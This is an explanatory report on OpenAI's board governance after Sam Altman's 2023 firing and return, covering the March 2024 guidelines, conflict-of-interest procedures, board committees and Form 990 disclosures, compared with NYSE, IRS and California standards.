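# OpenAI's March 2024 governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policy and board committees

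## How OpenAI was governed before March 2024 and what its directors said they were not told

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit controls it, and the nonprofit's board can hire and fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 8 March 2024, less than four months after firing and reinstating Altman, the board announced new corporate governance guidelines (a board's written rules on its duties, meetings and access to staff), a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and more board committees. Former directors had complained that Altman had not kept them informed. The new measures may give directors earlier and fuller information, or they may mainly write down practices that management already controlled. Which is true depends on how the board worked before and what information it missed.

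### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors answer for a mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 the lab's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power. They created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, underneath the nonprofit, as OpenAI (2019) described in a public post. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their money for first-round investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

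Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Everyone who invested signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. As Fortune (2023) noted when the board fired Altman, people who supply that much capital usually get some say over how a company uses it, and OpenAI's investors did not. The nonprofit still controls the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission alongside profit.

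OpenAI LP had about 100 employees in March 2019. By late 2023 press reports put its value at $80 billion to $90 billion, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia law blog. By then the board had shrunk from eight members to six. Three were executives: Altman, Brockman (who chaired the board) and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology.

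Outside directors in this position depend heavily on management, because they can do little about decisions they have not heard about. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit board oversees the people who run the organisation and, above all, chooses and evaluates the chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). To do that, it needs facts about products, tests and contracts, and nearly all of those facts start out with the people it has to evaluate. At most start-ups, large investors with votes would press for the same facts, but OpenAI's structure had deliberately removed that pressure. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investors, but that it needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. According to the Columbia post, the legal protection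 of OpenAI's charitable purposes also rested on how the directors carried out their duties.

### The firing, the return and the interim board

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that the directors removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples.

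The three outside directors were only half of the board, so they needed at least one executive to vote with them. They acted after senior executives had expressed "serious concerns" about Altman, according to Local News Matters' account of Toner's later testimony. The board did hear from people other than the chief executive, but apparently because individual executives chose to speak up, which is an unreliable basis for oversight.

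Altman was chief executive again four days later, on the following Tuesday, after employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed Altman left. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third member.

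Altman helped shape this outcome. He testified in 2026 that he had been willing to return only if a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" replaced the old one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to him. A chief executive may well tell more to directors he trusts, but directors who owe their seats partly to his terms may ask him less. Board advisers interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) thought the interim board was too small and had too little AI expertise. They also wanted it to find a better way to communicate with the chief executive.

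Taylor and Summers formed a Special Committee to look into what had happened. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, according to OpenAI's summary of the review, which *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* reprints. The review ended in March 2024 and concluded, in OpenAI's words, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board announced its new measures at the same time.

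### Sworn evidence from Musk v. Altman

The former directors' accounts come from interviews and articles in 2024 and from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded the competitor xAI in 2023, argued that Altman and Brockman had used a charity to enrich themselves. The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California.

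The trial settled very little about the board. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court did not rule on whether Altman had misled his directors, or on whether he and Brockman had properly handled their stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. The verdict neither clears them on those points nor proves the testimony against them.

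The remaining evidence is testimony under oath from Altman, several current directors and the directors who left. This is better evidence than a podcast because witnesses who lie risk a perjury charge and the other side's lawyers can question them. It is still slanted, since Musk's lawyers offered Toner's video deposition and presenting Altman as dishonest helped their case. The former directors gave a fuller reason for the firing under oath than they had in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes them on a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

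### The ChatGPT launch

Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast on 28 May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her first example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Altman replied two days later by video link to a conference in Geneva. According to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about a wider release plan, but he did not say that anyone had told the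 board about this particular launch.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, treats this answer as accepting the basic fact. But it argues that the omission was not clearly misconduct, because there is no public sign that the board had ever set a rule about which releases it wanted to hear about. That seems fair to Altman, because hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. The review cites a report in The Atlantic that employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

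But this defence is also a good argument for a fixed rule. If management tells directors only about the launches it expects to matter, directors will not hear about the ones it underestimates, such as ChatGPT.

### Statements about safety reviews

Toner's second complaint was more serious but, in 2024, much vaguer. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, quotes her as saying that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She said directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

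OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before release. Toner said in her deposition that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, in November 2023 without such a review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. She also testified that Microsoft had earlier released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said, as Local News Matters reported.

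Altman answered in general terms, according to reporters' accounts. He told the court that he was "not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", KTVU reported. He would not accept that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. In 2024, OpenAI replied that WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety did not drive the firing. That doesn't quite address Toner's complaint that directors had received wrong information about the checks, which could be true even if every model was safe. Schizer, an expert hired by Musk's lawyers, took a similar view when they asked him to assume their version of events. He said a board could not accept a false statement that no review was required, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

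Whether Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo was false depends on what the Deployment Safety Board's rules required for a new version of an existing model. A director who wanted to find out would have done better to ask a member of the Deployment Safety Board than to rely on the executive releasing the product.

### Altman's outside interests

The third complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young companies. Toner said that Altman owned the fund and had not told the board, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

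OpenAI had already explained Altman's ownership of the fund in February 2024. The company said that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to get started, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up his ownership that spring. If the company's account is accurate, it largely removes the suspicion that he stood to profit, but it does not explain why directors had not heard about the arrangement from him.

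Altman testified that he had fully disclosed the conflicts arising from his stakes in other organisations and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former director who also worked for Musk and has children with him, partly supports this. She described a proposal for OpenAI to buy large amounts of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which both Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The board knew about the interests, and neither man voted, but Zilis was still uneasy. The deal struck her as "super out of left field" and as a major bet on an unproven technology.

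A former director says that Altman did not tell the board about the fund, but the board did know about his stake in Helion. The limits that OpenAI published in 2019 would not have helped much in either case. They covered directors' stakes in OpenAI's own partnership, so they did not apply to a holding in a supplier or to a fund that merely carried OpenAI's name.

### A test for the March 2024 measures

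The three complaints suggest a practical test of whether directors would now learn of similar matters earlier, more fully, and from someone other than the chief executive. Examples include an upcoming product launch, a model that has skipped a safety review, and an executive's shares in a company with which OpenAI wants to sign a contract.

"Earlier" has to mean early enough for an objection to change the decision. "More fully" means in enough detail to judge the matter. A director who hears that a model passed its review learns very little without also hearing which tests the reviewers left out. The last part of the test probably matters most, because in each of the three complaints the directors were relying on Altman for information that bore on his own conduct or plans. A board that hears directly from safety reviewers, auditors or ordinary staff can compare their accounts with his.

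The test applies regardless of whether Toner or Altman remembers events more accurately. Even if Altman is right on every point, the launch of ChatGPT showed that the board had no reliable way to learn about a product that management considered minor. A new guideline that only gives directors a right to ask for information would not be enough. By Toner's account, the directors did not know in November 2022 that ChatGPT was coming, so they could not have asked for a briefing on it.

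## What OpenAI announced on 8 March 2024 and what it has kept private

In March 2024, OpenAI described its four new measures in about 50 words, in an announcement that was mostly about the WilmerHale review and the board's membership. It has not published its corporate governance guidelines, so outsiders cannot check whether they require management to tell directors about every launch in advance, a rule that would address the ChatGPT problem. The nonprofit's annual tax returns add some detail and point to one real change, in how directors and officers declare their outside interests.

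### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, the old board's advisers and OpenAI executives. They looked at management and governance problems that people had already raised with the old board, and at others the lawyers found. OpenAI did not say what these problems were.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his firing. The directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not obliged it to remove him.

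OpenAI's summary leaves open whether Altman misled his directors. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement of 17 November 2023 "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons, mainly that Altman had not been consistently candid. So WilmerHale accepted that the directors fired him because they believed this. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. This makes the new measures hard to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which failures they were meant to fix.

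WilmerHale also ruled out several possible causes of the firing: worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told customers, investors and partners. This list does not include statements to the board or Altman's outside interests. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy the same day, but did not say whether WilmerHale had found a weakness in the old policy or recommended any of the four measures.

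The public summary came from the Special Committee, not from WilmerHale. OpenAI said that the law firm "briefed the Special Committee several times" and did not mention a written report in the announcement. WilmerHale may have given only spoken briefings, or it may have written a report that OpenAI kept confidential. The difference matters to directors as well as the public, because someone who joined the board in March 2024 or later could read a report but could not have attended the earlier briefings.

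The Special Committee was not entirely detached from the events it was reviewing. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 (Form 990, the public return that most US charities file each year) lists 29 November 2023 as the date Taylor and Summers became directors. Altman formally became chief executive again that day under the same settlement, and their committee later recommended that the board endorse his return. This connection is a reason to want the evidence behind the recommendation, though it does not make the recommendation wrong.

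### The four measures in OpenAI's words

Tong and Tiwary, who covered the announcement for Reuters, wrote that the board "gave few details about those improvements". The wording bears them out.

- **Governance guidelines.** OpenAI said it was adopting "a new set of corporate governance guidelines". It did not say what they covered or whether they replaced an older set.
- **Conflict-of-interest policy.** OpenAI said only that it was strengthening the policy. It did not describe the old rules, the new ones or the people they apply to.
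- **Whistleblower hotline.** OpenAI called this "an anonymous reporting resource for all OpenAI employees and contractors". It is the most specific of the four descriptions, although it leaves out whether directors or managers receive the reports.
- **Board committees.** OpenAI said it was creating "additional Board committees" and named one, a Mission and Strategy committee "focused on implementation and advancement of the core mission of OpenAI". It gave no number of committees, no members and no charters (the documents that set out a committee's powers and duties).

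None of these descriptions mentions product launches or safety reviews, the subjects of two of Toner's three complaints. A rule about either would most likely be in the guidelines. OpenAI also said that the expanded board would "prioritize its crucial work to enhance the governance procedures", so the directors apparently regarded the package as unfinished.

OpenAI's statement was a press announcement, and privately held companies often publish nothing about their boards' internal rules. The announcement is too brief to be good evidence that the rules are strong, though its brevity does not mean that they are weak.

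Part of the package was probably in preparation before the crisis. The nonprofit reported on its *Form 990* for 2020 that it had no written whistleblower policy, and on its *Form 990* for 2022 that it would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". OpenAI had asked to extend the deadline for the 2022 return to 15 November 2023, two days before the board fired Altman. If OpenAI met that deadline, it was planning a governance update before WilmerHale began its review. This gives some support to the view that the March 2024 measures were overdue housekeeping. But the 2022 return mentions only the whistleblower policy, so the guidelines, the stronger conflict policy and the Mission and Strategy committee may all have been devised after the crisis.

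The measures also seem not to be part of the nonprofit's governing documents. On Form 990, an organisation must report significant changes to these documents, such as its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. On its 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, OpenAI reported none since its previous return. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports at least one change, but explains only the new name, OpenAI Foundation. The guidelines and the conflict policy are therefore probably ordinary board policies, which a board can usually rewrite by a vote without telling anyone outside.

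### The new directors and Altman's seat

OpenAI disclosed much more about people. In a second post that day, OpenAI (2024) gave detailed biographies of three new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, had been Sony's general counsel and had overseen its compliance work. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had earlier run the Facebook app.

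They joined D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor. Altman also rejoined the board that day, bringing it to seven members. OpenAI announced only Altman's return, and its 2024 tax return lists Brockman as a former director, so Gerut's report that Brockman would also rejoin the board appears to be mistaken.

OpenAI executives had held three of the six board seats before the firing. Now Altman was the only one of seven directors who worked at the company, so the outside directors no longer needed an executive's vote to overrule management. But the board had also lost Sutskever, who had seen the company from the inside and could speak to the other directors as an equal. Unless other managers or staff briefed them, the outside directors would depend on Altman for information even more than their predecessors had.

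The new directors knew how a well-informed board works. Seligman, for example, chaired the nominating and governance committee of the space company Intuitive Machines, according to Gerut. The tax returns suggest that directors began to spend more time on the job. OpenAI reported that its outside directors worked an average of three hours a week in 2023 and five in 2024. These are round estimates, but an increase is plausible for a board with several new committees.

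Directors' pay also changed. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, an online index of the nonprofit's returns, shows that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley received nothing in 2022, while two other outside directors received $75,000 each. In 2024 D'Angelo, Taylor and Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000. The money came from the nonprofit's related organisations, which are all part of the for-profit business that the directors oversee. Paid directors may prepare more thoroughly, but they also have something to lose if they fall out with management, though $140,000 is probably not a large sum for most of these people.

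### What OpenAI reports about conflicts of interest

Part VI of Form 990 covers governance, mostly through yes-or-no questions. Organisations explain some of their answers in an attachment called Schedule O. Tax law does not require a charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the charity must report on the form whether it has one.

For 2020, 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required directors, officers and key employees to disclose their interests every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. Because these yes-or-no answers stayed the same, they don't show whether the March 2024 measures made a difference.

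OpenAI used the same single sentence for 2021, 2022 and 2023 to describe how it monitored and enforced its conflict-of-interest policy. It said that the Secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered their questions. The Secretary, Chris Clark, was in charge of reminding Altman about conflicts but worked mostly for the business that Altman ran. In 2023, Clark spent about 10 hours a week on the nonprofit and 30 on its related organisations, which paid $325,000 of his $375,000 salary.

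OpenAI described a more demanding procedure for 2024. Directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict. Each year they must also acknowledge their duties under the policy, confirm that they comply with it and fill in a disclosure form. The audit committee oversees the process.

| Tax year | How OpenAI monitors conflicts | How the board handles the tax return | Public access to governing documents and conflict policy |
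|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Yearly reminder from the Secretary | The Secretary presents it to the board or a designee | On request |
| 2022 | Yearly reminder from the Secretary | The full board reviews and approves it | On request |
| 2023 | Yearly reminder from the Secretary | The audit committee approves it, then all directors receive it | Only as the law requires |
| 2024 | Yearly acknowledgement and disclosure form, under the audit committee | The audit committee approves it, then all directors receive it | Only as the law requires |

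This is the clearest public evidence that the March 2024 package changed something. Unlike a yearly reminder, a signed form gives independent directors a list to compare with the contracts they review, and proof if an executive leaves out a shareholding. However, OpenAI had reported a yearly disclosure requirement since at least 2020 and may already have used a form without mentioning it. The audit committee's oversight is more clearly new.

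The procedure still starts with people reporting their own interests, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that anyone checks the forms against other records. Because the form is yearly, an executive who buys shares in a supplier in February might not list them until the following January, unless the policy requires prompt disclosure. It may well do so, but OpenAI has not said. OpenAI also has not explained when a director with a conflict must leave the room or when the rest of the board learns of the conflict.

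It is also unclear which executives the procedure covers. OpenAI applies it to "directors and officers of the Organization", meaning the nonprofit. The 2024 return lists only Altman and Clark as current officers. Brockman, who was president of the business but no longer a director of the nonprofit, may or may not have to fill in the form, and the same is true of the for-profit company's other senior managers. These executives negotiate with suppliers and customers, so a policy that left them out would miss many important conflicts.

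OpenAI's "yes" on its tax returns about enforcing its conflict policy deserves less weight than the description that goes with it. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI also answered "yes" when asked whether it followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies. It then explained in Schedule O that it had no written joint venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries, although it had taken other steps to protect its charitable status. Perhaps whoever filled in the form thought those steps were close enough. Altman signed both returns, and so vouched for the enforcement of a policy that applies to him, though the audit committee approved the returns first.

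On its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reported no business transactions with its directors or officers, or with companies in which they held more than 35%. The returns neither confirm nor contradict press reports of deals with companies in which Altman has stakes, because the disclosure covers only the nonprofit and does not count stakes of less than 35%. The for-profit companies sign the large contracts. The nonprofit had one employee in 2024 and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants. ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions on the returns for 2016 and 2017 and on none since.

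### The audit committee

OpenAI did not mention an audit committee in its March 2024 announcement. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the company had set one up after Altman's return and adopted a new conflict policy. The word "additional" in the announcement implies that the board already had at least one committee, so the audit committee may have been created as part of the March changes or slightly earlier.

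According to the tax returns, which confirm that the committee exists, it approves the nonprofit's tax return and oversees the conflict policy. It consists solely of independent directors, which rules out Altman. A later Wall Street Journal article, quoted in a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026), described OpenAI's committee as one "to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers", including Altman. This suggests that the members look at individual cases, which is a stronger role than overseeing paperwork.

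OpenAI has not named the members on its returns or said how often they meet. It has also not said whether they can block a deal or only advise on it.

Their duty to report to the other directors may matter even more. Until the 2022 return, Clark presented each return to the board, and the directors approved it together. The audit committee now approves it, and the other directors receive a copy before OpenAI files it. A small group can study a document more closely than a full board can, but the other directors then depend on that group. For example, the audit committee might learn from a disclosure form that an executive has a stake in a chip supplier. If the full board later votes on a contract with that supplier, the form helps the board only if a committee member has told the other directors about the stake.

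For 2020, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it documented the meetings of committees that could act for the board, possibly because it had no such committees. It answered "yes" for 2023 and 2024. If the later answers are accurate, the audit committee has minutes, and a court or a congressional committee could ask for them.

### The Mission and Strategy committee

This is the only committee that OpenAI named in March 2024, and it has the least public documentation. The announcement describes its purpose in a single phrase and does not give its members, powers or meetings. The governance answers and explanations on the 2023 and 2024 returns do not mention it.

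That omission is weak evidence, since Form 990 does not require a list of committees. The Mission and Strategy committee may still meet every month. But OpenAI did describe another committee at some length in the 2024 return. It reported that it had formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the director Zico Kolter as chair, and that the committee had spent 90 days on recommendations in five areas, which OpenAI then adopted. It also mentioned the audit committee and a compensation committee that had approved Altman's pay. A committee devoted to the mission would have fitted naturally into that account of the charity's work.

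The committee's name does not make its role clear, and "implementation and advancement of the core mission" nearly describes the whole board's job. It could be a working group that sees product plans early and asks whether they serve the mission. Such a group would have been the right place for directors to hear about ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022. It could equally be a forum where directors discuss long-term plans that management has already drawn up. Neither the announcement nor the tax returns give any reason to prefer the first reading, so it would be a mistake to count the committee as a new source of information for directors.

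### Attempts to obtain the texts

OpenAI had told the tax authorities since its founding that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules, according to a report by the magazine WIRED excerpted in RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). When WIRED asked for these documents in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations.

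OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, dated the change to 2022 and said that it brought OpenAI into line with other companies, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024). Yet OpenAI still wrote "Documents available upon request" on its return for 2022. The question on the form concerns the tax year itself, so a change late in 2022 could explain the mismatch, or someone may have copied the old sentence without checking it. On the returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI replaced it with "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

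WIRED asked for OpenAI's old conflict-of-interest policy about three months before the company announced a stronger one. OpenAI's refusal left outsiders without a baseline for judging the new policy. If OpenAI had released the old text, it could later have published the new one to show exactly what it had improved.

On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also sought information from Altman, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024). Most of their questions concerned whistleblowers and product safety, but some dealt with conflicts of interest. They asked for a copy of the new conflict policy and a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman's interests, with the outcome of each. They also asked whether the committee or anyone else had ever required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision. The answers would have shown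 both what the policy said and how it worked in practice. Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August.

Whether or not OpenAI replied, it had still not disclosed details about the audit committee by April 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, repeated this point in a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026, prompted by reports about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders had invested. Comer asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or another officer who oversees the audit committee. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about that committee, and all current and previous conflict policies for directors and officers, by 22 May.

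Comer's request is broader than the earlier ones because it covers previous policies as well as the current one. Having both would let him compare them, which is not possible from OpenAI's announcement. But his letter is not a subpoena, and any documents would go to the committee, which could keep them confidential.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit and can demand its records, but that would not by itself make the texts public. Private individuals have less power to obtain the records. A listed company has outside shareholders who can demand some of its records, and many charities have members, but OpenAI reports that its nonprofit's only members are the directors, who elect one another.

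The two congressional letters do not mention the new governance guidelines, and WIRED made its request before they existed. Warren and Trahan asked how OpenAI reviews the safety of new products, but not what it must tell its board about them. Even a complete answer to Comer might therefore leave out the guidelines, the document most likely to settle whether management must tell directors about a launch in advance.

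## What governance guidelines, conflict policies and board committees normally require

OpenAI keeps its guidelines private, but large listed companies publish theirs, and the IRS offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI's lawyers probably worked from texts like these. Most of the usual clauses either give directors a right to ask questions or govern what directors do with facts they already have, and few require management to tell the board anything new.

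### Governance guidelines at listed companies

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has required listed companies to adopt and publish corporate governance guidelines since 2003. The rule, 303A.09, followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Critics had faulted Enron's directors for letting executives do business with the company, and investigators found that many directors had not understood the deals.

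*Corporate Governance Guidelines* (O'Hare, 2022) compares the guidelines of the fifty largest US public companies. The guidelines are typically seven to ten pages long, and all fifty sets cover the seven subjects the rule lists.

| Subject in rule 303A.09 | What the largest companies usually write | Effect on what directors know |
|---|---|---|
| Director qualifications | Independence, integrity and enough time for the job | Indirect |
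| Director responsibilities | Directors should attend meetings and read the papers beforehand | Direct, if management must send the papers early |
| Access to management and independent advisers | Directors may speak to managers and consult outside experts | Direct |
| Director pay | Fair and competitive | Very little |
| Orientation and continuing education | A programme for new directors, often with no further required training | Indirect |
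| Management succession | Who plans for replacing the chief executive | Indirect |
| Yearly self-evaluation | The board reviews its own performance | Direct, if directors ask whether they get the facts they need |

The access clause matters most here, and Amazon was the only one of the fifty companies to leave it out. The clause lets a director call an engineer without going through the chief executive, or hire an expert to examine a safety review. It would have helped a director who doubted Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo, but not one who had never heard of ChatGPT. Delaware, where the OpenAI nonprofit is incorporated, already lets directors inspect corporate records for purposes related to their duties, so the clause mainly adds access to people.

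Many companies go further than the rule requires. About three-quarters of the guidelines O'Hare read provide for sending directors papers before meetings, and all but two provide for sessions without management. In these sessions directors can speak freely about the chief executive, but they can share only what they already know unless they invite someone else, such as the head of safety. About half of the guidelines describe the board's role in overseeing risk.

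The guidelines also constrain boards less than they appear to. The NYSE requires companies only to disclose their practices, so a board that never evaluates itself can comply by disclosing that. Nine of the fifty companies state that their guidelines do not bind the board, and most of the others leave this unclear. Only Citigroup and Facebook promise to tell the public when the board departs from its guidelines.

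The NYSE's requirements did not apply to OpenAI in 2024 because it had no shares listed there. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, does not require governance guidelines. OpenAI also did not have to send shareholders a proxy statement, the yearly document in which US public companies describe how their boards work. It adopted its guidelines by choice, which is to its credit. But the NYSE's seven subjects do not include product launches or safety reviews, so OpenAI could have covered all seven and still had no rule about either.

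### The tax authority's sample conflict policy

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes an optional sample conflict-of-interest policy for charities that apply for tax exemption. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023* advise each charity to use the policy that suits it best. According to the IRS's *Form 1023* guidance, the policy is meant to protect a charity against charges that its insiders have acted improperly.

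The sample covers directors, principal officers and members of committees that exercise the board's powers. They have a "financial interest" if they own part of a company that does business with the charity, or receive pay from it. An interest through a relative counts, and so does a possible future stake in a company with which the charity is still negotiating. The procedure then runs as follows:

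1. The person discloses the interest to the directors or committee considering the deal, and gets a chance to disclose all the important facts.
2. The person leaves the room while the others discuss and vote on whether a conflict exists.
3. If it does, the person may make a presentation about the deal but must leave again for the discussion and the vote. This is recusal.
4. The chair may appoint someone without a stake to look for alternatives. The directors then decide whether the charity could reasonably get a better deal from a company that raises no conflict.
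5. If it could not, a majority of the disinterested directors (those with no stake in the matter) decide whether the deal is fair, reasonable and in the charity's interest.
6. The minutes record who disclosed what, who was present, which alternatives the directors discussed and how they voted.
7. Once a year, everyone whom the policy covers signs a statement that they have received the policy, understand it and will follow it.

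The sample's yearly statement contains no list of holdings, so the disclosure form that OpenAI reported for 2024 goes further. If directors have reasonable cause to think that someone has hidden an interest, the sample requires directors to ask for an explanation, investigate and impose discipline. But it doesn't assign anyone to look for hidden interests.

The sample's definition of an interest is narrow too. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* points out that personal and political ties can also divide a director's loyalties. Under the sample, a director who advises a competing AI lab without pay would have nothing to declare.

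The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that the draft instructions for the redesigned Form 990 asked charities to describe how they monitored proposed and ongoing transactions. Until 2023, OpenAI reported a yearly reminder, which hardly counts as monitoring by that standard.

### An invented example: a $100 million contract

Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a supplier that bids $100 million for a four-year contract. A rival offers the same service for $90 million. If the supplier wins, the company overpays by $10 million, and the chief executive's share of that is $1 million.

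Her real gain could be much larger. If investors value the supplier at five times its yearly revenue, an extra $25 million a year adds $125 million to its value and $12.5 million to her stake. To estimate this, directors need to know the size of her stake and roughly how the contract would affect the supplier, not only that she "has an interest".

| Step | If she declares the stake | If she never declares it |
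|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Directors learn of the 10% and can ask what it is worth | Directors see an ordinary bid |
| Judging the conflict | The others decide without her whether it matters | Nobody raises the question |
| Recusal | She explains why she likes the supplier, then leaves | She recommends the supplier and stays to vote |
| Alternatives | Someone without a stake finds the $90 million offer | Directors see the comparison her staff prepared |
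| Vote | Directors ask whether the supplier is worth $10 million more | Directors approve the contract without knowing what she gains |
| Minutes | A later auditor can see how the board handled the conflict | The minutes show a routine approval |
| Yearly statement | She confirms that she follows the policy | She signs the same statement, and it lists no holdings that could expose her |

Every later step depends on the first. If she stays silent, the safeguards fail and the records still look normal. Directors would then need another source of information, such as purchasing staff who ask each bidder to name its large shareholders and compare the answers with executives' disclosure forms.

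The sample also assumes that a board or committee considers the deal. In a company that spends billions on computing, management may be able to sign a $100 million contract without board approval. Even if the chief executive declared her stake truthfully and on time on a yearly form, the directors might not learn about the contract until months after her staff had signed it.

### What California and Delaware law add

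California law is stricter than the sample about who must know about a conflict. Under section 5233 of its Corporations Code, which FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 5233* reproduces in full, a charity's deal is "self-dealing" if a director has a material financial interest in it and no exception applies. The attorney general or a court can approve the deal. Otherwise, the usual way to protect it is to show that the charity made the deal for its own benefit, the terms were fair, the board approved it in advance, and no better arrangement was reasonably available.

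A majority of all directors in office must approve the deal, without counting the interested director's vote. On a board of seven, at least four of the other six must agree. They must also know the important facts about the deal and their colleague's stake in it. A committee can approve the deal instead only when the full board could not practicably do so beforehand, and the board must then ratify the decision at its next meeting. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* advises boards to give every director the facts and to keep them up to date until the vote.

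OpenAI's audit committee reportedly reviews executives' conflicts. Where section 5233 applies, the committee could not normally approve a deal on its own without informing the other directors. But when a director's only tie to the other company is a seat on its board, approval by an informed committee can be enough, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5234*.

It is much less certain whether section 5233 applies to OpenAI's large contracts. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog, California's attorney general holds that out-of-state charities operating in California must follow the state's self-dealing rules. But the section covers deals "to which the corporation is a party", and the OpenAI nonprofit's for-profit companies sign the large contracts. It also covers only directors' interests, so its plain wording does not cover Brockman, who is no longer a director of the nonprofit.

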